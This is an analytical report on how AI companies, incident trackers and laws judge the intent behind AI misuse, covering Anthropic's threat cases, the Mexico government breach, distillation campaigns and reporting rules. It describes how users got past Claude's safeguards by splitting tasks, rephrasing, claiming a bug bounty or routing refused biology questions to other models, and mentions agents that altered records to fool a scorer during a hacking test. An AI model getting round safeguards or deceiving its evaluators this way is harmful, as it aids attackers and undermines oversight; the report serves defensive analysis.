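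Users can hide a project by splitting it across many sessions. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles divided its work so that no single session revealed the whole aim. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. Programmers routinely break large jobs into small ones, so splitting is weak evidence of malicious intent until someone examines the pieces together.

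Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, among other places, and people there who disguise their location are usually breaking its rules knowingly. But the disguise is poor evidence of what they want to use Claude for. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

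A user's employer can also be a misleading clue to intent. Military laboratories develop vaccines for their own troops, and civilian scientists sometimes work for the military. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The volume of requests is more useful for telling an organisation from an individual than for telling good intentions from bad. In the GTG-14022 case, a user in China had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings on dissidents and other perceived threats. Anthropic took the steady volume as a sign of bureaucracy, and concluded with medium confidence that a contractor was working for government clients. The briefings' contents probably deserved more weight than the volume, since some recommended enforcement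 measures that only a state could carry out. A busy account may also belong to a reseller, in which case its total volume doesn't reflect any one customer's use.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also help someone develop a biological weapon. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It described the people involved as working scientists and wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm".

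The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. It could contribute to vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they would have done the work at a military research institute.

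The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but the combination of subject and institution worried Anthropic enough to investigate. Anthropic found a platform that let dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, use AI models while in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content. But its developers also used Claude outside that service for their own programming, and in those sessions they described academic researchers as customers who disliked Claude's refusals. They had arranged for a competitor's model to answer the requests that Claude would refuse.

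Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The developers then had Claude write much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, telling it that the code was a fix for excessive refusals. An honest virologist might have described the problem the same way. Claude also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, which emphasised what the altered virus had lost rather than what it had gained. Anthropic inferred from these papers that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

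None of this shows that anyone meant to build a weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was for that purpose, but that such work at a military institution was concerning.

In the second case, also from May 2026, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a highly lethal form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Such knowledge could help scientists recognise a natural strain that was about to cause a pandemic, but it could also help someone create such a strain, and the experiments could cause an accident. The plan was at an early stage, but labels in the data suggested that the research group had the virus itself.

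The researcher worked at a credible institution but connected through rented servers in the United States and used a private email service with an automatically generated name. Anthropic took this as a sign that the researcher knew they needed to stay hidden. But anyone who wanted to use Claude from an unsupported region would have needed to hide, whatever their research was for. The classifiers kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

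The account in the third case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, but it looked like one very secretive user. It had a random email address, connected through proxies that it shared with a group of banned accounts, and had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer, a scientist, had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The reseller had created the suspicious account details, so they were hardly evidence about the scientist.

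The application proposed to study genes that help these viruses defeat the immune system, and to show that removing one of them weakens the virus. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was a weaker virus. But Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to defeat the immune system.

The fourth researcher used Claude to catalogue toxins from venomous animals and then build software that designs improved versions. The stated purpose was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The catalogue also included starting points for molecules that paralyse, some of them related to toxins under export controls. Anthropic noted that the work belonged to a state-supported programme, that international assessments had raised concerns about this kind of toxin research in that location,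 and that the researcher had cited articles on the dual use of protein design. The citations show that the researcher was aware of the danger, but a careful scientist should be aware of it too.

In the fifth case, a researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme, mostly for medical purposes. The work also covered a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the bacterial toxin and the viral proteins vague. This is probably the most suspicious detail in the last two cases. But the vagueness was presumably aimed at the reports' readers, and a scientist might want it either to protect an unpublished idea from rivals or to conceal a weapon.

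Anthropic banned the researchers in the fourth and fifth cases under its regional rules, for using Claude from places where the company offers no service. It could apply those rules by knowing where the researchers were, without deciding what they intended. If a colleague had done the same work in a supported country, Anthropic would have had to judge the research itself.

The classifier had let through most of the work in these two cases by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier can't allow all the benefit while preventing all the harm. The company wants to offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has verified.

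The company also argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones would hide their intent. If that is right, an innocent explanation is weak evidence of innocence, but it isn't evidence of guilt either, because honest scientists give innocent explanations too.

Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An investigator who judged the programme by these researchers' intentions would wrongly conclude that it was harmless, even if they had read those intentions correctly.

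### Ordinary requests that add up

Putting the pieces together told Anthropic much more in GTG-27006, a procurement case. The user described himself or herself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. With Claude's help, the user looked for several kinds of goods:

- German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, supposedly for civilian biomedical work
- several thousand wafers for solar cells of the kind used in space
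- oxygen systems for aircrews
- computer and encryption systems, through Russia's state platform for defence purchases

The user had also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard. Most of the requests to Claude were for price quotes, supplier lists, tender documents and emails, and Anthropic found them "individually mundane". A reviewer who saw one email asking a Chinese distributor for magnetometers would have had little reason to object. The emails hid the final customer by describing the buyer as part of an unnamed research organisation.

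The user was more candid in briefings for their director, which Claude helped write. The briefings cited the European export controls, acknowledged that these made direct supply impossible, and explained how to route the goods through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". They are strong evidence of intent to evade the controls because the user had no reason to mislead the director.

The purpose of some purchases is unclear. Some orders cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers, but Anthropic could not confirm the final customer for others. The user may only have wanted to do their job.

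In the biology cases, Anthropic also assembled the pieces, but the result was a fuller description of research that was still dual use.

### Inferring distillation from scale and structure

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. Developers often use it to make cheaper models, and it is not illegal. Anthropic calls it illicit when a developer extracts the abilities of another company's model covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. A single question and answer can't show whether distillation is illicit, because a student and a rival laboratory may ask for the same code.

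Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

At the peak, that is at most about 860 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A single AI agent working on a large program for an honest customer could match that pace. The structure of the requests was better evidence. They carried one fixed instruction designed to collect Claude's reasoning along with its answers, and the operators converted the results into training data. Ordinary customers have no obvious reason to do this thousands of times a day. Alibaba also used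 Claude to help build its systems for developing models, which presumably helped Anthropic see where the data went.

Scale can also fail to reveal intent. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot spread the requests over 5,380 accounts, so each account averaged fewer than six a day. Many of the requests would have looked like normal use because they came from people with real tasks.

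Those customers thought they were using Kimi. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Someone who looked only at the account might have blamed that customer for evading Anthropic's regional limits, when Moonshot was responsible.

The case against MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is more circumstantial. Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models. It infers that the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges for training, because the company hides its owner and sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Both facts would also fit a business that resold the models its customers wanted.

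The US and Chinese governments disagree more about how to characterize distillation than about whether it happened. In September 2026, three US security agencies called Chinese companies' distillation "aggressive, malicious" and said the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is common, is "essentially a neutral technical means", and is also used by American companies, and it accused the United States of double standards, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026). *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (CNA, 2026) reports that the ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

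Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, according to a US official.

The Chinese defence is right about the technique but doesn't explain the fake accounts, which are the best evidence that the operators knew Anthropic would object. Knowing that a supplier would object is different from wanting to harm it, though, and the likely motive was to build a better model for less money, which every AI company wants to do. Calling this "malicious" therefore adds little to the finding that the companies did it deliberately and in breach of the terms of use.

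### Why people try to get past safeguards

People who try to jailbreak a language model usually give reasons other than bad intent, so an attempt alone is not a clear sign of it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports interviews with people who tried to make language models misbehave. Most did it for fun, and many were curious about what the models could do. One asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Some were making art, and others worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly.

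A later survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), found a similar mixture of motives. In it, 13.4% of participants reported jailbreaking for entertainment, 14.2% to explore a model's abilities and limits, and 13.2% to get specific information. Some had more than one reason.

People who wanted information are the hardest to interpret, because they may have wanted something dangerous or something harmless that an overcautious model had refused. Both studies also relied on what people were willing to tell researchers, and criminals are unlikely to volunteer or answer candidly. The results are good evidence that many jailbreakers mean no harm, but they can't show what proportion mean harm, or which of a company's own users do.

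### The breaches in Mexico

The attacker who used Claude to break into Mexican government systems plainly meant to steal data, but investigators did not know why. Claims Journal (2026) reported the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli company that had found the attacker's conversations with Claude, which outsiders seldom have, in publicly accessible material. Gambit published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention.

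The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that in a legitimate bug bounty "you don't need to hide your actions". This inference from the content was sensible and correct. The attacker then changed approach, got past the safeguards and had Claude run thousands of commands on government networks, although Claude still refused at times.

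By the time of the report in February 2026, the attacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit thought the attacker wanted as many government employees' identities as possible, but didn't know what, if anything, the attacker had done with them. It hadn't linked the attack to any known group and didn't believe a foreign government was behind it. The attacker had also asked Claude where else to find such data, which suggested to Gambit that the attacker had chosen some targets opportunistically.

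The state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems, and the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's requests. But Gambit's fuller report in April described extensive use of both companies' models against nine government organisations, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. OpenAI may have been referring only to the attempts it had detected.

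One target was a water utility in Monterrey. An investigator who knew only about that intrusion might have suspected planned sabotage, as US agencies did with Volt Typhoon. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, analysed more than 350 files and other traces from the utility and still described the adversary as unknown. The other targets suggest that the attacker was more likely looking for data, but could also have noticed a chance to do damage.

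The security company SOCRadar later reported that the attacker had built a system for forging official tax certificates from real government data. Forged certificates would be valuable to people committing fraud, so money is now the most likely motive. But the system doesn't prove that the attacker sold any certificates, and someone who wanted to embarrass the government might have built it as a demonstration.

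Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the attacker's accounts without waiting for an answer about motive. The conversations already contained enough evidence of intent.

### How well models read intent

A model has to judge a request when it arrives, usually with less evidence than an investigator has. It can wrongly refuse an honest user or wrongly help a malicious one. If both users send the same text and the model has no other evidence, it can't make one mistake less often without making the other more often.

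Suppose the model refuses a particular request 30% of the time. It will wrongly refuse 30% of the honest users who send it and wrongly help 70% of the malicious ones. If it refuses 80% of the time instead, the figures become 80% and 20%. The two error rates add up to 100%, however capable the model is.

Information from outside the text can lower that total. In an invented example, if account history raised suspicion about 60% of malicious users and 10% of honest ones, a model that refused only the suspicious accounts would wrongly refuse 10% of honest users and wrongly help 40% of malicious ones. Account history can also mislead, as it did in the third biology case. A limited answer that helps an honest user but is of little use to an attacker can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess.

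*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) examined requests that look like legitimate ones. In a user study, 72.6% of responses to a request related to pornography leaned towards refusing it, compared with 66.3% for bomb-making, 34.7% for a cyberattack and 13.7% for fraud. Since the requests gave no clue to the user's intent, people seem to have reacted to the topic. The largest group of responses to the cyberattack request, 42.1%, was neutral or unsure.

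The researchers also built a filter that blocked many requests of this kind, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it would block. The block rate alone doesn't show how accurate the filter is, because a filter that refused every request would block even more.

Real cases include many individual mistakes, but they aren't enough to calculate error rates. In GTG-14021, Claude refused to prepare a weekly report for a user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese security services. When the user rephrased the request with the same intent, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". Anthropic can publish only the cases it catches, and honest users who give up after a refusal may leave no sign that the model was wrong to refuse.

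Newer tests try to isolate the effect of intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, keeping the subject and level of detail as similar as possible. Otherwise a model might appear to recognise malice when it was only reacting to more technical language. By the test's standard, a good model helps fully with the harmless version and limits its help with the other two.

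This measures whether a model responds sensibly to the intent that a prompt conveys, which may not be the user's real intent. A malicious user can word a request so that it seems harmless. The attacker in Mexico tried this by mentioning a bug bounty, and Claude recognized the deception only because the same person had also asked it to delete logs.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) puts more emphasis on what the model produces. It divides each of 430 security tasks into three phases, which are explaining a flaw, writing a program that demonstrates it, and writing a working exploit. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the demonstration only causes a crash under a testing tool, which proves that the flaw exists without giving an attacker any new ability. The phases show how far a model will go towards producing something an attacker could use. They don't distinguish honest users from malicious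 ones, because a tester with the owner's permission may also need a working exploit.

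## How AI incident databases and reporting laws record intent

The editors of AI incident databases work mainly from news reports, and some trackers rely on a language model to classify incidents. The resulting labels are still used to support claims about how much AI harm is deliberate. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reported harm, one set of labels marks 4% of incidents as deliberate and another marks 42%. The two sets cover different incidents and also record the intent of different people.

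### Whose intent the trackers record

AIID's own records have no field for intent. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to include documented harm whether it was accidental, negligent or malicious, and to keep speculation about motive out of the description. They also rule out an "Unknown Actor" tag. An editor who can't name the attacker should use a role that the source supports, or leave the name out. The choice of role can still convey a judgement about intent, because "scammers" implies dishonesty and "social media users" doesn't.

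AIID also hosts labels from outside schemes, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes the first version of this scheme, in which the field "Probable level of intent" has three values: "Accident" (72 incidents), "Unclear" (24) and "Deliberate or expected" (4). The last value applies if at least one of the people or organisations responsible for the system expected it to act more or less as it did. A fraudster who runs a voice-cloning tool could count as responsible for it, but someone who tricks another company's chatbot would not, so that person's intent doesn't affect the label.

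CSET's second version has the same gap. Its question about intent, as listed in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, is "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" If the answer is yes, the annotator also records whether the harm was the expected one. CSET applied its scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in other publications, uses a broader definition of intent. Harm is "Intentional" if a report presents it as the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, "Unintentional" if it was unexpected, and "Other" if the intent isn't clear. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* taxonomy lists 416 incidents as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as other.

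A separate MIT field records the main cause of each incident, listing AI for 699 of these 988 incidents, a human for 281 and something else for 8. Only 289 incidents have a main cause other than AI, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have AI as their main cause. The goal behind an "intentional" incident could be a developer's, a user's or the model's own, so the 416 can't be read as a count of attacks.

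The OECD has designed a form that anyone could use to report an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out its 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory question asks how the AI system is related to the incident, and the answers include "overreliance and intentional misuse". That answer covers both a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from a diagnosis tool and someone who uses face recognition to watch people without their consent. Reporters can tick an optional box for use in an "unintended/wrongful way", but an empty box could mean "no" or "don't know".

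*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, describes a tactic by what the adversary is attempting, such as gaining access to an AI model. A thief, a spy and a researcher could all share this immediate aim. MITRE's *Threat informed defense to secure AI* (2024) draws its case studies from realistic exercises as well as real attacks, so the adversary may be a researcher.

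MITRE also lets companies share incidents privately. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that MITRE anonymises the incidents and requires few details, to encourage companies to take part. As a result, readers may not learn the victim's identity, which is often one of the better clues to motive.

| Tracker | Field closest to intent | Values | Who fills it in | If intent is unknown |
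|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID's own record | None | None | Editors, from public sources | Leave it out |
| CSET, first version | Probable level of intent | Accident; Unclear; Deliberate or expected | Two annotators, from AIID reports | "Unclear" |
| MIT scheme | Intent | Intentional; Unintentional; Other | A language model, from AIID reports | "Other" |
| OECD reporting form | The AI system's link to the incident | The system caused the incident, contributed to it or failed to act; someone made an error; someone misused the system or relied on it too much (a single answer); the system broke legal rules; other | Whoever submits the report | "Other", with an explanation |
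| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic | A list of immediate aims | MITRE, from attacks and exercises | A tactic doesn't cover motive |

### Whether coders agree

CSET's annotators found intent unclear in 24% of incidents, while the MIT labels put only 1% under "Other". Later incidents may be easier to judge, since many involve deepfake scams. But a language model may also tend to assign a definite label without enough evidence, as the models in SecLog-Bench did when they named attack stages.

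*RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of AI incidents from the news, labels every incident as either intentional or unintentional, with no option for unclear cases. If coders had to sort CSET's 100 incidents this way, the intentional share could be anywhere from 4% to 28%, depending on how they labeled the 24 unclear ones.

Published tests of agreement mostly concern questions easier than intent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested how well people agreed with each other and with a language model on whether incidents matched a topic. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of people averaged 0.56 on injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 on chatbots. The model's agreement with people was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81, but each average came from only three to six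 pairs of coders. If half the incidents had matched the topic, a kappa of 0.56 would mean that two people agreed about 78% of the time. They would probably agree less often about intent.

Coders' background knowledge also matters. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) presents a scheme for AI security incidents. Three of its researchers coded the same five incidents and disagreed most about the harm, a subject two of them knew much less about than the third.

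The MIT labels have been tested less than their use in statistics would suggest. Mylius, who built the classifier, estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of its severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* now says that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. The project's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, still says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. None of these sources gives a separate figure for intent.

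Even perfect agreement would have a limit here. Two coders who read the same article will tend to repeat its reporter's guess.

### Coding motive at scale

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to record more than whether harm was deliberate. For *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), they collected about 200 media reports of misuse published between January 2023 and March 2024 and coded the tactics and apparent goals. The most common goal, in 27% of cases, was to influence public opinion. Making money and committing fraud were also common.

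These goals overlap, because some describe an intended result and others a reason for wanting it. The French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites was trying to influence readers, presumably for a fee. A coder could correctly put it under either public opinion or profit. The study also had to rely on what journalists reported, so its figures describe the motives visible in the press.

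Later projects have covered more incidents but generally recorded less about why they happened. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts more than 200 AIID cases into six mechanisms. Three are intentional and are defined by the kind of deliberate act: harm by design, misuse of an AI system, and attacks on an AI system. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups news stories by subject rather than motive, using 14 themes such as child safety and cyberattacks.

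The MIT AI Incident Tracker has the widest coverage of AIID, with 1,600 incidents, and tags about half as intentional. A researcher could use this tag to find deliberate harm, but would have to read the reports to tell fraud from protest.

### One chatbot, two records

Suppose a furniture shop puts a chatbot on its website. An unidentified visitor spends an hour giving it role-play instructions until it insults disabled customers, and then posts screenshots. The story spreads, and the shop switches the chatbot off. The visitor may have been a prankster, a former employee or someone who wanted to expose weak safeguards.

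| Question | CSET, first version | MIT scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The shop | A human, the visitor |
| Was it intended? | Accident | Intentional |
| What kind of problem was it? | Robustness, because the chatbot behaved unsafely in response to unusual input | A security vulnerability, or exposure to toxic content |

Both records are correct under their own definitions. CSET's annotator has to judge what the shop expected, and the shop plainly didn't expect this. The visitor's aims aren't part of that question, so not knowing who the visitor was doesn't make the label "Unclear". The MIT coder has to judge whether the harm was the expected result of pursuing a goal, and an hour of effort suggests that it was.

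The MIT record could also change depending on the news coverage. If reports blame the chatbot, the coder may name AI as the main cause and mark the harm as unintentional instead of deliberate, even though the conversation log is the same.

McGregor's *AI Incident Database*, a set of slides for the US standards agency NIST, offers a third way to classify the event. It separates accidents, misuse and security incidents, and counts misuse as a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. An analyst could apply that test by reading the shop's instructions to the chatbot, without guessing what the visitor wanted. But none of the three records would help anyone judge whether the visitor was likely to come back.

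### How a first guess becomes a statistic

Reporters often have to describe an incident before anyone understands it. The OECD's monitor, which collects AI incidents from the news, can preserve that early description. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model writes each event's summary and other details from three news articles when the event enters the monitor. The main details listed in the overview, such as harm type and severity, don't include intent, but a summary can easily imply it.

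The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and it carries a warning that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. PromptLock's correction came a week after the announcement, so a monitor working this way could have kept the original "ransomware" label and counted the correction as a new event.

The MIT labels also depend on reporters. In the version that Mylius described, the classifier read the full reports, including journalists' commentary, then summarised the incident and assigned the intent label. A second step rated severity, and Mylius kept the commentary out of that step because it had contributed to errors.

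AIID's editors revise records. Atherton and McGregor tell them to change a description when new information alters the essential event, the harm or the part AI played, and to update tags when they learn who was responsible. If later reporting undermines a record's basic premise, they should revise or remove it. News about motive alone wouldn't usually require a change, which makes sense because the records leave motive out. But a label from another scheme would stay the same until someone reran the classifier or corrected it by hand. Copied labels can also fall behind. The MIT labels on AIID's own site cover 988 incidents, against 1,600 in the tracker.

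A small bias in the first reports could noticeably change the totals. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 incidents have no clear motive and reporters describe two-thirds of those as attacks. A coder who follows the reporters will classify 160 more incidents as deliberate, which raises the deliberate share by 16 percentage points without any new evidence.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud and scams also rose, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. Much of the increase is probably real, since someone using a cloned voice to ask for money is hard to explain as an accident. But reporters may also have become more interested in deepfakes, and Atherton and McGregor warn that spectacular cases are likely to be overrepresented in AIID.

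### What the reporting laws require

For the most part, the new laws on AI incidents avoid the question of intent. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare their definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
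- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty to report therefore depends on harm. If a medical system gives a fatal recommendation, the duty is the same whether an attacker tampered with the system or a programmer made a mistake. Near misses fall outside the definition, so the authorities may never learn of an attack that someone stops in time. Some researchers want reporting to be compulsory for near misses too.

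California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. If a spy copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not meet the first definition. A developer may therefore have nothing to report after an attack with no visible benefit to the attacker.

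The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour don't count. This provision comes closer than any other in the three laws to requiring a judgment about intent, specifically the model's. A developer would have to decide whether the model was deceiving it or had made an error that looked like deception. The Hugging Face intrusion would be a hard case, because the agents altered records to fool a scorer during a test meant to measure hacking.

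New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have tied reporting to much greater harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
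| EU AI Act | Serious harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Harm, or deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours |

Developers will often have to report before anyone knows the motive. Kaspersky took 27 days, longer than any of these deadlines, to prove that someone had forged the evidence in Olympic Destroyer, and that proof didn't explain why the attackers had targeted the Games.

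The European Commission's reporting template asks in the first report what went wrong and what the likely cause is, but the definitive causes can wait for the final report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that open questions like these may produce uninformative answers unless a proper investigation follows. If officials compile their statistics from first reports, they will repeat the press-based trackers' mistake.

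AIID's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies the technical causes of incidents, marks each label as "known" or "potential". Regulators could do the same for intent and add the date of the judgement, so that anyone counting deliberate incidents could leave out the early guesses.

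## Responses that ignore intent and what they cost

Under most AI reporting laws, harm alone creates a duty to report, so a company can comply before it knows what an attacker wanted. Defenders can also choose many of their other responses without knowing the attacker's intent. They then don't have to judge motives correctly, but they will also stop some people who meant no harm.

### When a rough guess is enough

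A company notices that someone has logged in to its cloud account from an unfamiliar country. The person could be an intruder or an employee on holiday. Replacing the account's credentials would cost $20,000 in staff time and interrupted work either way, while ignoring an intruder would cost $1 million.

Call the cost of acting against a harmless actor C, which is $20,000 here, and the loss from not acting against a hostile one L. L is $980,000, because the company would have had to spend $20,000 to stop the intruder anyway. If p is the probability that the actor is hostile, acting wastes (1 − p) × C on average, and waiting loses p × L. Acting is cheaper when:

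p > C ÷ (C + L)

The threshold is therefore 2%, so the company should replace the credentials even if its analysts disagree about whether the chance of hostility is 20% or 80%. At 20%, replacing them wastes $16,000 on average, while waiting loses $196,000. At 80%, the figures are $4,000 and $784,000.

If the only effective response were to take the company's whole service offline, C might also be $980,000, and the threshold would rise to 50%. The analyst who estimates a 20% probability would leave the service running and the one who estimates 80% would shut it down, so their disagreement would be worth resolving. If C were $8.82 million, the threshold would be 90% and neither would shut it down.

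The rule still needs a rough probability of hostility, and L is usually a guess too. The rule also treats the decision as a single choice, but a company can often take a minor step at once and investigate before it takes a more disruptive one.

When an AI company refuses a type of request, each honest user may lose only a little, but many honest users are affected. Suppose one in 10,000 people who send a certain request is hostile, and a refusal costs each of the others $5 worth of time. Refusing makes sense only if a hostile user would do more than about $50,000 of damage with the answer. The damage may exceed that for a question about making a virus more dangerous, but not for a routine question about passwords.

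### Cutting off an intruder

Government guidance has long put containment ahead of finding the culprit. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012, warned that identifying an attacking computer could be "time-consuming and futile", and advised responders to generally concentrate on containment and recovery. Identifying the person who used that computer, and their reasons, is usually even harder.

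*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the 2012 guide, recommends prioritising incidents by scope, likely impact, urgency and available resources. It also tells responders to try to identify the threat actors during analysis, but doesn't make this a condition for containment. It suggests automating some containment, such as moving an infected computer to an isolated network. When software does this within seconds, it acts before anyone can work out the attacker's motive.

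The guidance does list the attacker's character as one of six example factors that responders might use to judge risk. Nelson and colleagues also note that after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker whose methods are not fully known, a victim may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system. This fits the threshold rule, because replacing hardware costs far more than replacing passwords and so needs better evidence.

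Containment can itself cause harm. NIST described malware that regularly contacts another machine and starts overwriting the disk when it gets no reply, so disconnecting the infected computer triggers the damage. Responders sometimes prefer to divert an attacker into an isolated system and watch, which could provide evidence of intent. But Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker might reach other systems, and they advise responders to consult their lawyers first.

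Hugging Face contained its July 2026 intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The same steps would have made sense against a criminal or a spy.

In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from their test across its systems, and responders couldn't distinguish it from real rootkits, which are malware that hides an intruder's presence. If the responders had known that the agents were trying to pass a test, they might have rebuilt less. But Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, thinks rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from misleading evidence. On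 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff accepted a harmless explanation for their agents' scanning and let the evaluation continue.

### Limits on rate and access

A spending limit caps losses even before anyone notices an attack. If the invented firm with the stolen API key had limited its use to $200 a day, the thief could have cost it at most $1,400 in a week, whether the requests were for a translated thriller or came from a broken script. The thief who took METR's key used an average of nearly $29,000 worth of credits a day. METR later added spending alerts, which help only if someone reacts to them. A limit takes effect automatically, but it can also cut off an honest firm on its busiest day.

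Moonshot spread its traffic to Claude across thousands of accounts, which kept each account's traffic low and made rate limits easier to evade. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would also have stopped almost every ordinary customer.

Companies can also limit each account to the systems its user needs, a practice called least privilege. This reduces L, so the company can wait for better evidence. If the suspicious login could lead to a loss of only $80,000 beyond the cost of acting, instead of $980,000, the threshold for replacing the credentials would rise from 2% to 20%.

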